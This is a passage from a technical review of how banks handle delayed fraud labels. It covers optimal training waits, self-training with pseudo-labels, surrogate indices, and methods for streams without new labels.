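The propensities can also change after the bank estimates them. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and colleagues note that conversion delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and can change over time. Suppose the example bank introduces phone alerts and complaints arrive at 0.06 a day instead of 0.03. After 30 days, 83% of frauds have a label, but the bank still divides by 59%, so it estimates a fraud rate of 1.41% when the true rate is still 1%. If complaints slowed to 0.02 a day instead, it would estimate 0.76%. Every method in this section has this problem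 if it estimates the delay from older cases. The classifiers that Yang and colleagues use need final labels, so they cannot adjust to a new delay pattern until those labels arrive.

The bank can notice the change earlier by estimating the fraud rate of the same batch of payments several times as it ages. Dhama recommends a similar check with different maturity windows. If fraud has become more common, the estimate starts higher and stays there. If complaints are only arriving faster, the estimate falls as the batch ages, from 1.81% after 7 days to 1.41% after 30 and 1.07% after 90. The check takes weeks, and during that time the bank cannot be sure whether fraud has increased or complaints are arriving faster.

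## How long to wait before training

The longer the bank waits before training on a payment, the more complaints it has received and the older its data are. A short formula combines these two effects and gives the best waiting time w.

### The formula

Take a model trained with a correction for missing labels, such as the triply robust estimator. If its assumptions hold, the correction removes the bias, but the model can still learn only from labels that have arrived. With a share F(w) of them, its estimates are about as noisy as if the bank had F(w) times as many cases. Each day of waiting also adds the drift rate v. Apart from errors that do not depend on w, the total is

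E(w) = C ÷ F(w) + v·w,

where C is the noise that remains when every label is in.

Let labels arrive at an exponential rate L, which is 0.03 a day for the example bank, so that F(w) = 1 − e^(−Lw). Waiting another day pays as long as it cuts the noise by more than v. At the best wait the two are equal:

C·L·e^(−Lw) ÷ (1 − e^(−Lw))² = v.

The left side equals CL ÷ (4 sinh²(Lw/2)), where sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z)) ÷ 2. Solving for w gives

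w* = (2/L) · asinh(½ √(CL/v)),

where asinh z = ln(z + √(z² + 1)) is the inverse of sinh.

When drift is fast (v much larger than CL), asinh z is close to z and the best wait is about √(C/(Lv)). If drift becomes ten times faster, the best wait shrinks by a factor of √10, or about three. When drift is slow, the best wait is about ln(CL/v) ÷ L. If drift becomes ten times slower still, the wait grows by ln 10 ÷ L, which is 77 days for the example bank.

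The time it takes to release a model does not affect w*, the waiting time that minimizes error, because it adds the same amount of error at every waiting time. A release lag of 28 days, for example, adds 28v.

### The zero-day result

Dhama's paper on label recovery uses the same error formula, with error measured as the mean squared error of the predicted fraud probabilities. Its theorem on the optimal training delay gives a best wait of 0 days in all three examples, and the paper concludes that a network can retrain continuously on payments it has just authorised. But F(0) is 0, so C ÷ F(w) is infinite at w = 0, and no finite drift rate can make zero the best wait.

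The zero comes from the approximation w ≈ ln(CL/v) ÷ L, which Dhama derives for drift much slower than CL but applies to all cases, replacing negative results with 0. At CL/v = 100 the approximation is within 1% of the exact answer. At CL/v = 1 it gives 0, while the exact answer is 0.96 ÷ L, or 32 days for L = 0.03. All three examples have a CL/v below 1.

| Example | C | L per day | v per day | CL/v | Approximation | Exact best wait |
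|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical card network | 0.0308 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.924 | −3 days | 31 days |
| Faster drift | 0.0308 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.092 | −79 days | 10 days |
| Real-time payments | 0.0818 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.020 | −778 days | 29 days |

For the typical card network, Dhama assumes 1% fraud, a heterogeneity factor of 1.5, an approval rate of 85%, a reporting rate of 70% and a factor of 0.81 for wrong labels. The variance of a label is then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which the heterogeneity factor raises to 0.01485. Dividing by 0.482, the product of the approval rate, the reporting rate and the factor for wrong labels, gives C = 0.0308.

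Then CL/v = 0.0308 × 0.03 ÷ 0.001 = 0.924. Half its square root is 0.481, and asinh 0.481 = 0.464. Multiplying by 2 ÷ 0.03 = 66.7 gives 30.9 days. The totals on either side confirm it:

| Wait | Noise, C ÷ F(w) | Staleness, vw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.042 | 0.001 | 1.043 |
| 14 days | 0.090 | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| 31 days | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| 77 days | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.111 |

The formula treats all training payments as w days old. In practice a bank trains on a window of payments, and the older ones have more labels. If the noise depends on the total number of labels in a 30-day window, the best wait for the youngest payment falls to 17 days for the typical network, 14 days for real-time payments and 0 days for the faster drift. Training without waiting can therefore be right, but only because the window also contains older payments.

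These figures are not recommendations for a real network, because the inputs are unrealistic. With 1% fraud, the mean squared change in the fraud probability cannot exceed 0.02, and a drift of 0.001 a day passes that limit after 20 days. A model that classifies every payment as genuine would have an error of at most 0.01 on the same scale, which is an eighth of the minimum in the table.

The value of C is also doubtful. Dhama first divides it by the 10 million training payments, then drops the division, arguing that the prediction error for a single payment does not benefit from the full sample. With the division, C is 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the best wait is about 15 minutes. That C suits a network that estimates only the overall fraud rate. A model with 100 parameters has roughly 100 times as much noise, so its best wait is 2.4 hours. Dropping the division is equivalent to assuming the model has 10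 million parameters.

### Waiting until the bias is small enough

Without a correction, early training also causes bias. For this case Dhama proposes waiting until the bias falls below a tolerance. The bias starts at ζ, the difference in fraud rate between payments without labels and payments with them, and shrinks as ζe^(−Lw). It reaches the tolerance ε after

w = ln(ζ/ε) ÷ L.

With a starting bias ζ of 5 percentage points, a tolerance ε of 0.5 points and L = 0.03, the wait is 77 days. Because the tolerance is a tenth of the starting bias, 90% of the labels have arrived by then.

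This rule does not include the drift rate, so it gives the same 77 days when fraud changes ten times faster, although Dhama puts the staleness after 77 days at 0.77 in that case and calls it "catastrophically large". Dhama then suggests a compromise of 35 to 50 days without deriving it. For real-time payments, the rule gives 358 days.

Drift is easy to include. Squared bias plus staleness is ζ²e^(−2Lw) + vw, which is smallest at

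w = ln(2Lζ²/v) ÷ (2L).

This gives 77 days only if v is about 0.0000015 a day, some 670 times slower than the drift assumed for the typical network. At the assumed drift, bias hardly changes the best wait, which is 31.3 days for the uncorrected model and 30.9 for the corrected one if both have the same noise term. Dhama estimates that the correction lets a network train two to four months earlier, but the gain calculated from the paper's own error formula and inputs is about eight hours.

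With other inputs, the correction can shorten the wait considerably. If drift is 0.0000015 a day and the model has 100 parameters, the best wait is under 3 days with the correction and 77 days without it. The size of the reduction therefore depends on C and v, which a bank has to measure.

### Estimating C, L and v by replay

A bank can estimate L, C and v from its own past data. It estimates L from the maturity curve. For C and v, it picks a past month whose labels are now mature and trains several models as if that month were about to begin, each with a different wait. Every model trains on the same number of payments and uses only the complaints that had arrived by its training date. The bank then scores that month's payments with each model and compares the scores with the final labels.

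Suppose the example bank finds error rates of 0.836% with a wait of 15 days, 0.789% with 30 and 0.860% with 60. The model for these is E₀ + C ÷ F(w) + vw, where E₀ is the error that no choice of w removes. F is 36%, 59% and 83% at the three ages, so 1 ÷ F is 2.76, 1.69 and 1.20. Subtracting the 30-day equation from the other two removes E₀:

- 1.07C − 15v = 0.047
- −0.49C + 30v = 0.071

The solution is C = 0.10 points and v = 0.004 points a day, so the formula gives a best wait of 28 days. The bank needs at least three waits to solve for the three unknowns, and with more it can check whether the curve has the assumed shape.

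The estimates don't need to be precise, since any wait between 20 and 40 days gives an error rate within about 0.015 points of the minimum. An error rate measured on 1,000,000 payments has a standard error of about 0.009 points, so one test month can show that 30 days is better than 60 but can't distinguish 25 from 30. Several test months also show how much v varies.

If the bank only needs the best wait under past conditions, it can use the one with the lowest error in the replay. The formula can estimate the best wait under conditions the bank has not yet met. If drift doubled, the best wait would fall from 28 days to 20. Faster labels would also shorten it. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports delays from a working fraud detection system, which blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large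 majority within a week to ten days. An exponential curve through the one-day figure has L = 0.36, which would make the best wait about 7 days with the example bank's C and v.

A test of waiting times has to replay events in the order they happened. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies a related trade-off. Some labels are wrong when first read and become more reliable with age, but data collection has a fixed deadline, so a longer wait leaves fewer cases. In a simulation of this trade-off, the excess error fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero at a wait of 6 time units, then rose again. On a static file of 16 million Criteo ad clicks, longer waits always helped, because the file already contains every label and waiting longer removed no cases. A bank that tests waiting times on a finished table of past payments would wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that it should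 wait as long as possible.

### What breaks the formula

The term vw is accurate only if error grows by the same amount every day. A sudden attack breaks that assumption, and a replay over quiet months won't show the risk. If drift in those months were ten times slower than the bank's average, the formula would give a wait of 75 days, and the first examples of the next attack would not reach the model's training data until 75 days after it began. Averaging v over many months takes the attacks into account, but the result is too high for the quiet months and too low just after an attack starts.

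The best wait also differs between groups of customers whose labels arrive at different speeds. With the same C and v for both groups, it is 21 days for customers who get phone alerts (L = 0.05) and 49 days for those who read monthly statements (L = 0.01). A single wait between the two is too long for the first group and too short for the second. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that correction methods often assume a stable delay pattern. When the pattern changes, some bias remains after correction, and the formula has no term for it.

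The formula also assumes that noise and staleness add up and that staleness grows in proportion to age. Whether this holds depends on the error measure. Dhama measures drift by the squared change in the fraud probability. If the probability wanders at random, its squared change grows in proportion to time. If it moves steadily in one direction, the squared change grows with the square of the time. The staleness term is then kw², and for fast drift the best wait is about (C/(2Lk))^(1/3). A tenfold increase in the speed of drift multiplies k by 100 and shortens the wait by a factor of 4.6 instead of 3.2. For measures such as the AUC, or the share of fraud among the riskiest 0.5% of payments, there is no reason to expect noise and staleness to add up. A bank that cares about such a measure can still compare waits by replay, but the formula is not a reliable way to predict results for waits it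 has not tried.

### Comparisons on real data

In *Follow the Prophet*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) simulated hourly updates on the Criteo clicks, a public Tencent dataset and about 200 million records from Tencent's own advertising system. After each update, the model predicted outcomes for the next hour's clicks. One baseline trained only on clicks older than a fixed age. With a well-tuned age, it beat fake-negative weighting, calibration and every other method tested except the paper's own. The comparison did not include elapsed-time sampling or Defer.

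The method that did beat it uses several waits at once. One network predicts whether a click will lead to a conversion within 1, 7, 14, 21 and 30 days, and a second learns how to weight the five predictions for each click. To train the second network, Li and colleagues used older clicks with complete labels to find which prediction came closest to that of a model trained on complete labels. On Criteo, 60% of conversions arrive within a day, but the one-day prediction was closest for only 9% of clicks. The 14-, 21- and 30-day predictions were each closest for about a quarter. No single wait suited all clicks, much as the alert and statement customers need different waits.

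Waiting for complete labels did worse than correcting early ones on data from Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* compared a model retrained daily on complete labels with methods that update continuously and correct for missing conversions. The daily model closed 47% of the gap in purchase-prediction AUC between a model that is never updated and one that gets true labels immediately. Fake-negative calibration closed 64% and the paper's own method 77%. This doesn't contradict the result of Li and colleagues, since the best waiting time is rarely long enough to collect every label.

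The same paper tested waits of about 4 minutes to 6 hours before a click first enters the training data. For purchases, 72 minutes was best, and longer waits gave worse results. For refunds, results were stable up to about 14 minutes and then declined, and a long wait could be worse than none. These waits are short because late purchases and refunds still enter the data when they arrive, which corrects cases that were added too early. A bank that trains on each payment only once cannot make this correction.

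With a good model of the delay, the length of the first wait may matter little. In tests on Criteo with six waits between 1 and 24 hours, *TWICE* closed 89.6% to 91.0% of the gap in average penalty between an uncorrected model and one with true labels. The competing methods improved as the wait grew but stayed behind. Both ends of the gap were remeasured for each wait, so the absolute error may have changed even though the percentage stayed steady.

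The length of the outcome period matters too. *Personalized Interpolation* (2025) reports that models for conversions within a day can usually be trained directly on the observed labels, but that for a seven-day period the delay becomes a critical bottleneck. In lending, Kennedy, Mac Namee and colleagues (2013), in *A window of opportunity*, used seven years of Irish credit data to predict default among existing borrowers and found that logistic regression got significantly worse when the outcome period exceeded six months. A six-month period also halves the wait compared with a one-year period, but misses later defaults.

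## Pseudo-labels and early signals

A bank can train on recent payments before complaints arrive by giving each payment an estimated label, called a pseudo-label. The triply robust estimator produces one kind, but two others are more common. In self-training, the model scores recent payments from their usual features, and those scores become the labels. With early signals, the label comes from something that happened after the payment, such as the customer freezing the card. Unlike self-training, this adds information about which payments were fraudulent.

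### Training a model on its own scores

Write the model's score as f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the raw output that training adjusts. If q is the label, the derivative of the training penalty with respect to z is

f − q.

If the bank uses the model's own probability as a soft label, then q = f, the derivative is zero and training doesn't change the model. Drawing a label of 1 with probability f, and 0 otherwise, doesn't help either, because the average derivative is f(f − 1) + (1 − f)f = 0. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, state more generally that no model fits these soft labels better than the model that produced them.

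Soft labels can slow learning. Suppose the old model gives one type of payment a 10% fraud score, but 1,000 newly labelled payments of that type show that the fraud rate is now 20%. If the bank adds 9,000 recent payments of the same type, with the old model's 10% score as their soft label, the new model learns a rate of 11%.

Self-training therefore changes the model only if the labels differ from its scores. The bank can round the scores to 0 or 1 (sharpening), drop the uncertain cases, or use a different model to assign the labels. Rounding helps when the two classes form separate groups, because it pushes the boundary into the empty space between them, but it does harm when the classes overlap. If 30% of a certain type of payment is fraudulent and the model correctly scores these payments at 30%, rounding labels them all genuine. The next model scores them lower, so they fall below the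 20% threshold and nobody reviews them. The following round labels them genuine with more confidence.

When 1% of payments are fraudulent, almost every payment that a model is 95% sure about is genuine, so keeping only the confident pseudo-labels would leave very few frauds in the new training data.

### Following slow drift

Self-training in small steps can keep up with some changes. Suppose that genuine payments lie between 0 and 10 on some feature, frauds lie between 20 and 30, and a model trained on true labels puts the boundary at 15. Each month both groups move up by 4.

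After one month genuine payments lie between 4 and 14, so the old boundary still labels everything correctly. Retraining on these labels puts the new boundary in the middle of the gap between the two classes, at 19. After the second month it moves to 23, and so on. A model with its boundary left at 15 would flag 30% of genuine payments after two months and all of them after four.

If the same four months of change happened overnight, genuine payments would lie between 16 and 26. The old boundary would label every payment as fraud, and retraining on those labels couldn't correct the error. In this example, self-training is safe as long as the data move between rounds by less than the margin of 5, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest cases.

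Kumar and colleagues proved a theorem about this. Their loss counts cases on the wrong side of the boundary in full and cases too close to it in part. If the data move by ρ and the margin is 1/R, one round of self-training can multiply the loss by up to 2 ÷ (1 − ρR), plus smaller terms. When the data move by half the margin, the factor is 4, so a 1% loss could become 4% after one round and 16% after two. Even when the data don't move, one round can double the loss. They also constructed a case where the loss grows exponentially even with unlimited unlabelled data.

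The proof requires both regularisation and a cap on the training loss. Regularisation penalises extreme parameters and so keeps the boundary away from the data. Without it, the old model already fits its own rounded labels perfectly and doesn't need to change. The cap prevents a few wrong labels far from the boundary from shifting it.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) replaces the exponential growth in the error bound with the sum of the starting error, a term proportional to the total distance the data have moved, and sampling error that grows with the number of rounds. The analysis uses the model's own output as the label and treats rounding that output to a class as a small modification, but training on unrounded output barely changes the model. Applying the paper's first lemma to the first and last periods gives a frozen model a bound with the same distance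 term and no sampling error from the rounds. The result therefore bounds the harm from self-training but doesn't show that self-training beats leaving the model unchanged.

The evidence that it does comes from experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by up to 5 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60. They also trained on the yearbook portraits from 1905 to 1935 and tested on those from 1969 to 1973, when hairstyles were changing.

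| Method | Accuracy, rotated digits | Accuracy, portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the last period only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all periods pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training one period at a time | 87.9% | 83.8% |

In a second run on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with rounded labels and regularisation, 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels. The unregularised network reached only 55% even with 20,000 images in each period instead of 2,000.

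According to *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025), later work has focused on constructing the in-between periods and making each step more robust. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6% on the portraits. On the digits, removing the in-between data reduced accuracy more than any other change.

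Self-training depends more on how far each case moves than on how slowly the mix changes. In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the slowly turning digits with a mixture in which the share of digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees rose by 5 percentage points per step. Period-by-period self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for adapting directly. A new fraud attack usually resembles this mixture. Its share of payments may grow slowly, but even its first payment can look very different from earlier fraud. The theory also assumes a constant share of positives, and an attack changes that share. If fraud changes while the payments look the same, self-training has no signal to adapt to.

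### Signals that arrive after the prediction

The delayed feedback model already uses the absence of a complaint as an early signal. If a payment's initial fraud score was 20% and nobody has complained after 30 days, the model gives it a fraud label of 0.092. This label is lower than the original score because it takes into account the 30 days without a complaint.

Gaikwad tested this idea in a simulation where the labels of one class arrive much faster than those of the other. Training on pseudo-labels gave a lower error than inverse-propensity weighting at every sample size, because weighting ignores the cases without labels. Discarding those cases or counting them as negative left an excess error of about 0.025 regardless of the amount of data. But the simulation used oracle pseudo-labels, calculated from true probabilities that a real system would have to estimate.

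Before a final label arrives, a payment company may see the customer freeze the card, contest another payment or fail to pay the next bill. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turns post-transaction signals into pseudo-labels for models that predict nonpayment, meaning users who don't pay for a service or whose transactions are later reversed. Final labels take weeks or months, and the behaviour that precedes nonpayment changes quickly. The pseudo-labels add some label noise but reduce bias from drift. The researchers tested the method offline and online on several of Meta's systems. On live traffic, it produced a statistically significant increase in revenue after subtracting losses from nonpayment.

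They describe their pseudo-labels as short-term proxies or surrogate indices. A surrogate index is built in three steps. With s for the early signals, the bank would:

1. take older payments with complete labels and fit a model g(x, s), the probability of fraud given both the features and the signals;
2. compute g(x, s) for recent payments, whose signals have arrived but whose labels haven't;
3. train the deployed model f(x) to predict these values from the features alone, since the signals won't exist yet when the next payment needs a decision.

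The link between signals and fraud is still estimated from old payments, but the signals come from new ones. If more customers than usual freeze their cards after a certain type of payment, the pseudo-labels for that type rise within days.

The replay example shows roughly how good such labels must be. With the best wait, 28 days, noise and staleness together add 0.29 percentage points to the bank's error. With signals that arrive within 7 days, staleness would add 0.03 points. Training on them would therefore give lower error than the 28-day wait as long as their noise and bias add less than 0.26 points. With complete labels, noise adds 0.10 points.

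*TRIDENT-Seq* first trains a network, without fraud labels, to connect the beginning of an account's history with what the account did afterwards, then trains it on labels. In a shopping business, with a quarter of the labels, this raised the share of fraud caught in the riskiest 0.5% of payments from 5.7% to 7.9%, though each figure varied by about 2 points between runs. With a tenth of the labels, the share rose from 4.8% to 6.0%. Labels in this test were scarce rather than late, so it doesn't show how well the method copes with drift.

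### Surrogates in statistics

Medical researchers have long used tumour size as a stand-in for survival in cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They report that in a California job-training experiment, employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the real long-term data.

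An estimate can be more precise than the true outcome it replaces, because the true outcome contains chance variation unrelated to the programme and a correct prediction leaves that variation out. For the same reason, a correct g gives less noisy labels than real complaints do. The noise that Sarig and colleagues accept must come from elsewhere, most likely from estimating g. If a bank fits g on a few hundred old frauds, the errors in g affect the labels of all recent payments, so adding more recent payments doesn't average them out.

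Raw early signals are a poor substitute for a surrogate index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to treat, judged by revenue over 18 months. A rule trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice. After the first month, the effect estimated with a surrogate index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue.

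### When a surrogate misleads

According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method assumes a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, surrogacy, and comparability. Surrogacy means that, given the signals and features, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. Comparability means that the link from signals to outcome is the same in the old and new data. For a bank, the "treatment" is whatever has changed about fraud since the old labels were collected.

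Suppose 2% of some kind of payment used to be fraudulent, and customers froze the card within a week after 50% of frauds and 1% of genuine payments. By Bayes' rule, 50.5% of payments followed by a freeze were fraudulent, and 1.0% of the others. The surrogate index applies these two rates to the new share of freezes. The alternative is to assume that the 50% and the 1% are stable and solve for the fraud rate p:

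share of freezes = 0.5p + 0.01(1 − p).

| What happens | True fraud rate | Cards frozen | Surrogate index | Solving for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2% | 1.98% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Fraud becomes five times as common | 10% | 5.90% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| The app gets a freeze button, and genuine customers freeze three times as often | 2% | 3.94% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| New frauds are small subscriptions that nobody notices in the first week | 10% | 1.90% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

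In the second row, the index misses most of the increase. When fraud is more common, a larger share of the frozen cards belongs to victims, so the old 50.5% is too low and comparability fails. Solving for p works because fraud causes freezes and victims react as they did before. But with 1,000 payments, that estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, against 0.4 for the index. The new freeze button also shifts this estimate more than it shifts the index. Neither method detects frauds that cause no early signal.

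The right assumption about an early signal depends on whether the signal leads to the outcome or results from it. Missing the first instalment is a step towards default, so a lender has more reason to assume that the share of these borrowers who default is stable. Even that share can change in a recession.

A bank can't always test for these problems. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compared seven estimators of treatment effects, some of which use short-term signals. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. Yet a test for the problem detected it in just 11% of random splits. The test did detect the same kind of problem in data from almost 14 million Criteo users. In a simulation, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 made smaller violations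 detectable, but smaller violations were also enough to make the confidence intervals unreliable.

Like the doubly robust estimator, prediction-powered inference corrects for errors in the pseudo-labels by adding the average error among the labelled cases (truth minus prediction) to the average prediction. Chen recommends it as the main analysis, provided the labelled cases are a random sample and include enough positive outcomes. In the bank's data the labelled cases are mostly the oldest, so the correction reflects past errors in the pseudo-labels. In Chen's simulations, the method failed when effects drifted while cases were still coming in. It also performed poorly on rare purchases, with 95% intervals that contained the truth 85% of the time in a sample of 30,000 Criteo users.

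A hidden common cause can reverse the direction of an estimate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

Systematic errors in a proxy also spread to the model trained on it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) considers rearrest as a proxy for committing another crime. If police patrol some districts more heavily, people there are rearrested more often for the same behaviour, and a model that uses district as a feature will predict higher risk for them. Adding features can therefore make a model worse. At the bank, customers with the app freeze cards more readily than customers without it. A g that uses only the freeze would overestimate app users' risk, so it should also include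 whether the customer has the app.

### Twelve methods at equal cost

Botos and colleagues tested whether recent unlabelled photographs can make up for late labels, in the experiments that measured the accuracy lost to delay. The baseline ignored the unlabelled images and trained on whatever labels had arrived. The alternatives were of three types:

- Pseudo-labelling used a slowly changing copy of the network to label the new images, and the network trained on these along with old labelled ones.
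- Self-supervised learning trained the network on the images without any labels, mostly by teaching it to represent two altered versions of the same image alike.
- Test-time adaptation updated a copy of the network just before each prediction, typically so as to make its predictions more certain, which is a form of sharpening.

For each type, the table shows how much of the accuracy lost to delay was recovered at delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps. A negative number means the type did worse than the baseline. FMoW is a set of satellite images from 2002 to 2017, sorted by land use.

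| Dataset | Better of pseudo-labels and self-supervision | Test-time adaptation | Importance-weighted memory sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | −27%, −2%, −7% | −87%, −44%, −36% | 33%, 19%, 16% |
| CGLM | −29%, −27%, −23% | −77%, −67%, −62% | 100%, 93%, 87% |
| FMoW | Near zero | −480%, −227%, −159% | 140%, 67%, 45% |
| Yearbook | Near zero | 4%, 11%, 11% | 1%, 0%, 0% |

The percentages for FMoW are extreme because a delay of 10 steps lowers performance by only about 2.5 points there. According to Botos and colleagues, test-time adaptation fails because it assumes a finished model and plenty of data from a stable new situation, while in the stream the model is still training and receives only a few images at a time.

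Whether self-supervision beats the baseline depends on how the comparison measures compute. Botos and colleagues counted backward passes, the part of training that computes how to change the network. A self-supervised or pseudo-labelling update needs two, one for labelled and one for unlabelled images, so with equal compute the baseline gets twice as many updates. When both got the same number of updates, the best self-supervised methods beat the baseline. On the first tenth of CLOC, with a delay of 10 steps and five updates per step, the baseline reached 7.5% and self-supervision as much as 9.6%.

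Further updates hardly helped the baseline, so self-supervision would probably have won on the first tenth of the stream even with equal computing, although it lost over the whole stream. Botos and colleagues also tuned the settings on that tenth, which may have inflated self-supervision's result. A bank that retrains once a month can usually do twice the computing, so the equal-computing result shouldn't rule out these methods there. That result matters more for a system that has to update between batches.

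### Importance-weighted memory sampling

The method that Botos and colleagues propose never trains on an estimated label. It uses the recent images only to decide which old labelled images the network should see again:

1. The network predicts a class for each new image.
2. From a memory of labelled images, the method takes those whose true label matches the predicted class.
3. It compares the new image with each of them, using the network's internal description of the image (the numbers just before its final layer).
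4. It draws one old image at random, with similar images more likely, and trains on it with its true label.

These images replace the newest labelled batch, which the baseline uses. The method stores the network's internal representation of each image the first time the network processes it, so the search adds less than 1% to the computation needed for predictions. Selecting images by class and then by similarity scored 7.8 points higher than selecting by similarity alone.

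On CGLM this recovered almost all the lost accuracy, but part of the gain has little to do with delay. The reference without delay used ordinary sampling, and on FMoW the method beat it despite late labels. Better sampling might have raised the reference's accuracy too, which would lower the recovery percentages.

The method failed when a new image didn't resemble stored images with the same label. Many CLOC photographs, such as close-ups of flowers, contain no clue to their location, so the search finds similar pictures from the wrong place. In the yearbook data, a memory containing only short-haired boys has no examples of a new hairstyle.

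To prepare for August, a bank using the method would train on last winter's foreign payments, which all have complete labels. This corrects for covariate drift but not for concept drift, because the old payments reflect the old relationship between features and fraud. The bank would also need to change the first step, because assigning each payment its most likely class would label almost all of them genuine and make frauds even rarer in training than in reality. It could instead draw each payment's class at random according to its score.

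### Soft labels, hard labels or only true ones

Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, gives a rule for choosing between soft and hard pseudo-labels. The rule needs no new labels and applies to regressions that use the class as an input. Suppose the bank wants to know how much more often customers close their accounts after a fraud, adjusting for age. It knows who closed an account, but for recent payments it has only a fraud score p.

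Hard labels make the effect look smaller than it is. If half the payments score 0.3 and half 0.7, rounding gives the two groups labels of 0 and 1, but their true fraud rates differ by only 0.4. If fraud raises closures by 10 points, closures differ by 4 points between the groups, so a regression on the rounded labels estimates an effect of 4 points instead of 10. Kurbucz calls the shrinkage factor κ (0.4 here), and the bank can compute it from the scores and the ages alone.

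The other quantity, V*, is the average variance of the score among payments with the same value of the control variables, here age. If V* is near zero, the score contains little beyond age and the soft-label estimate becomes very noisy. The rule compares three estimates:

- If the soft-label estimate would have a larger standard error than a regression on the truly labelled cases alone, use only the labelled cases.
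- Otherwise, if κ is far from 1 at every rounding threshold, use soft labels.
- Otherwise either kind is acceptable, and Kurbucz recommends soft labels because they don't depend on a threshold.

In a simulation with a true effect of 1, soft labels gave estimates close to 1, while hard labels with a threshold of 0.5 gave 0.25. Keeping only cases with at least 95% confidence was worst, leaving an average of 57 of 3,000 cases and a mean squared error 456 times that of soft labels.

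The labelled cases alone were nevertheless hard to beat, and soft labels did worse than them in all five settings. Kurbucz writes that soft labels did better when the score was highly informative, citing a ratio of 1.71 between the two errors, but the table defines a ratio above 1 as meaning that soft labels did worse. On census data for 30,162 people, with 2,000 true labels, the mean squared error was 0.02 for the labelled cases alone, 0.05 for hard labels and 1.47 for soft labels. The rule correctly favours the labelled cases there. But κ was about 0.92, so if those cases had not been available, the rule's third step would have recommended soft labels, the worst of the three.

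The rule also assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution and that p is calibrated among customers of every age. Both assumptions may fail when labels arrive late, because the score comes from a model trained on older payments. In the simulations, a calibration error of 0.05 in the worst direction shifted the estimated effect by 0.2. The rule doesn't measure classification accuracy, so a bank choosing labels for retraining its fraud model would do better to test each kind of label by replay.

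## Working without any new labels

Some systems get one batch of labelled cases at the start and only unlabelled cases afterwards. Data-stream researchers call this extreme verification latency. Souza, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Data Stream Classification Guided by Clustering on Nonstationary Environments*, give the examples of sensors and robots, where labelling new data costs too much. Methods for this setting replace the missing labels with an assumption about how the classes behave, and they work only while that assumption holds.

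### Following the classes as they move

Souza and colleagues' SCARGC method groups cases into clusters and passes labels from old clusters to new ones. Suppose the bank uses one feature, the amount paid. The labelled batch has equal numbers of genuine payments, centred on 20, and frauds, centred on 60. Each cluster is 10 units wide.

1. The bank trains a first classifier, with its boundary at 40. The clustering algorithm k-means divides the labelled payments into two clusters, with centres at 20 and 60.
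2. New payments arrive without labels. The classifier scores each one, and the bank stores them in a pool.
3. When the pool is full, k-means divides it into two clusters. Their centres are now at 35 and 75.
4. Each new centre takes the label of the nearest old one. The centre at 35 is 15 from the old genuine centre and 25 from the old fraud centre, so it becomes genuine. The centre at 75 becomes fraud.
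5. Every payment in the pool takes the label of its cluster, and the bank retrains the classifier on them. The boundary moves to 55, and the bank returns to step 2.

If both clusters move another 15 units, the centres are at 50 and 90 and the boundary is at 70.

Dyer, Capo and Polikar (2014) introduced COMPOSE for the same setting. It passes individual cases, instead of cluster centres, from one batch to the next. It labels the new batch with the help of a few labelled cases, draws a tight outline around each class and removes the outer layers. The cases left in the middle serve as the labelled data for the next batch, since the middle of a class is the part most likely to overlap with its next position.

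The outlines are slow to compute when there are many features. In *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms*, Umer and Polikar (2020) found that COMPOSE took almost nine hours on a ten-feature stream used to identify people by their typing rhythm. A later version that skips the outlines and passes every case on took about one second and was slightly more accurate, at 85.9% against 84.3%.

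*An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency* (Fahy and Yang, 2023) represents each class by a population of small spheres. A new case gets the label of the nearest sphere that contains it. Spheres gain fitness when they contain many new cases and lose it when they stop receiving cases. If spheres of different classes contain the same case, their fitness drops to zero. After each batch, a genetic algorithm combines and slightly alters the fittest spheres within each class, so the population moves towards the current cases.

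### When tracking loses a class

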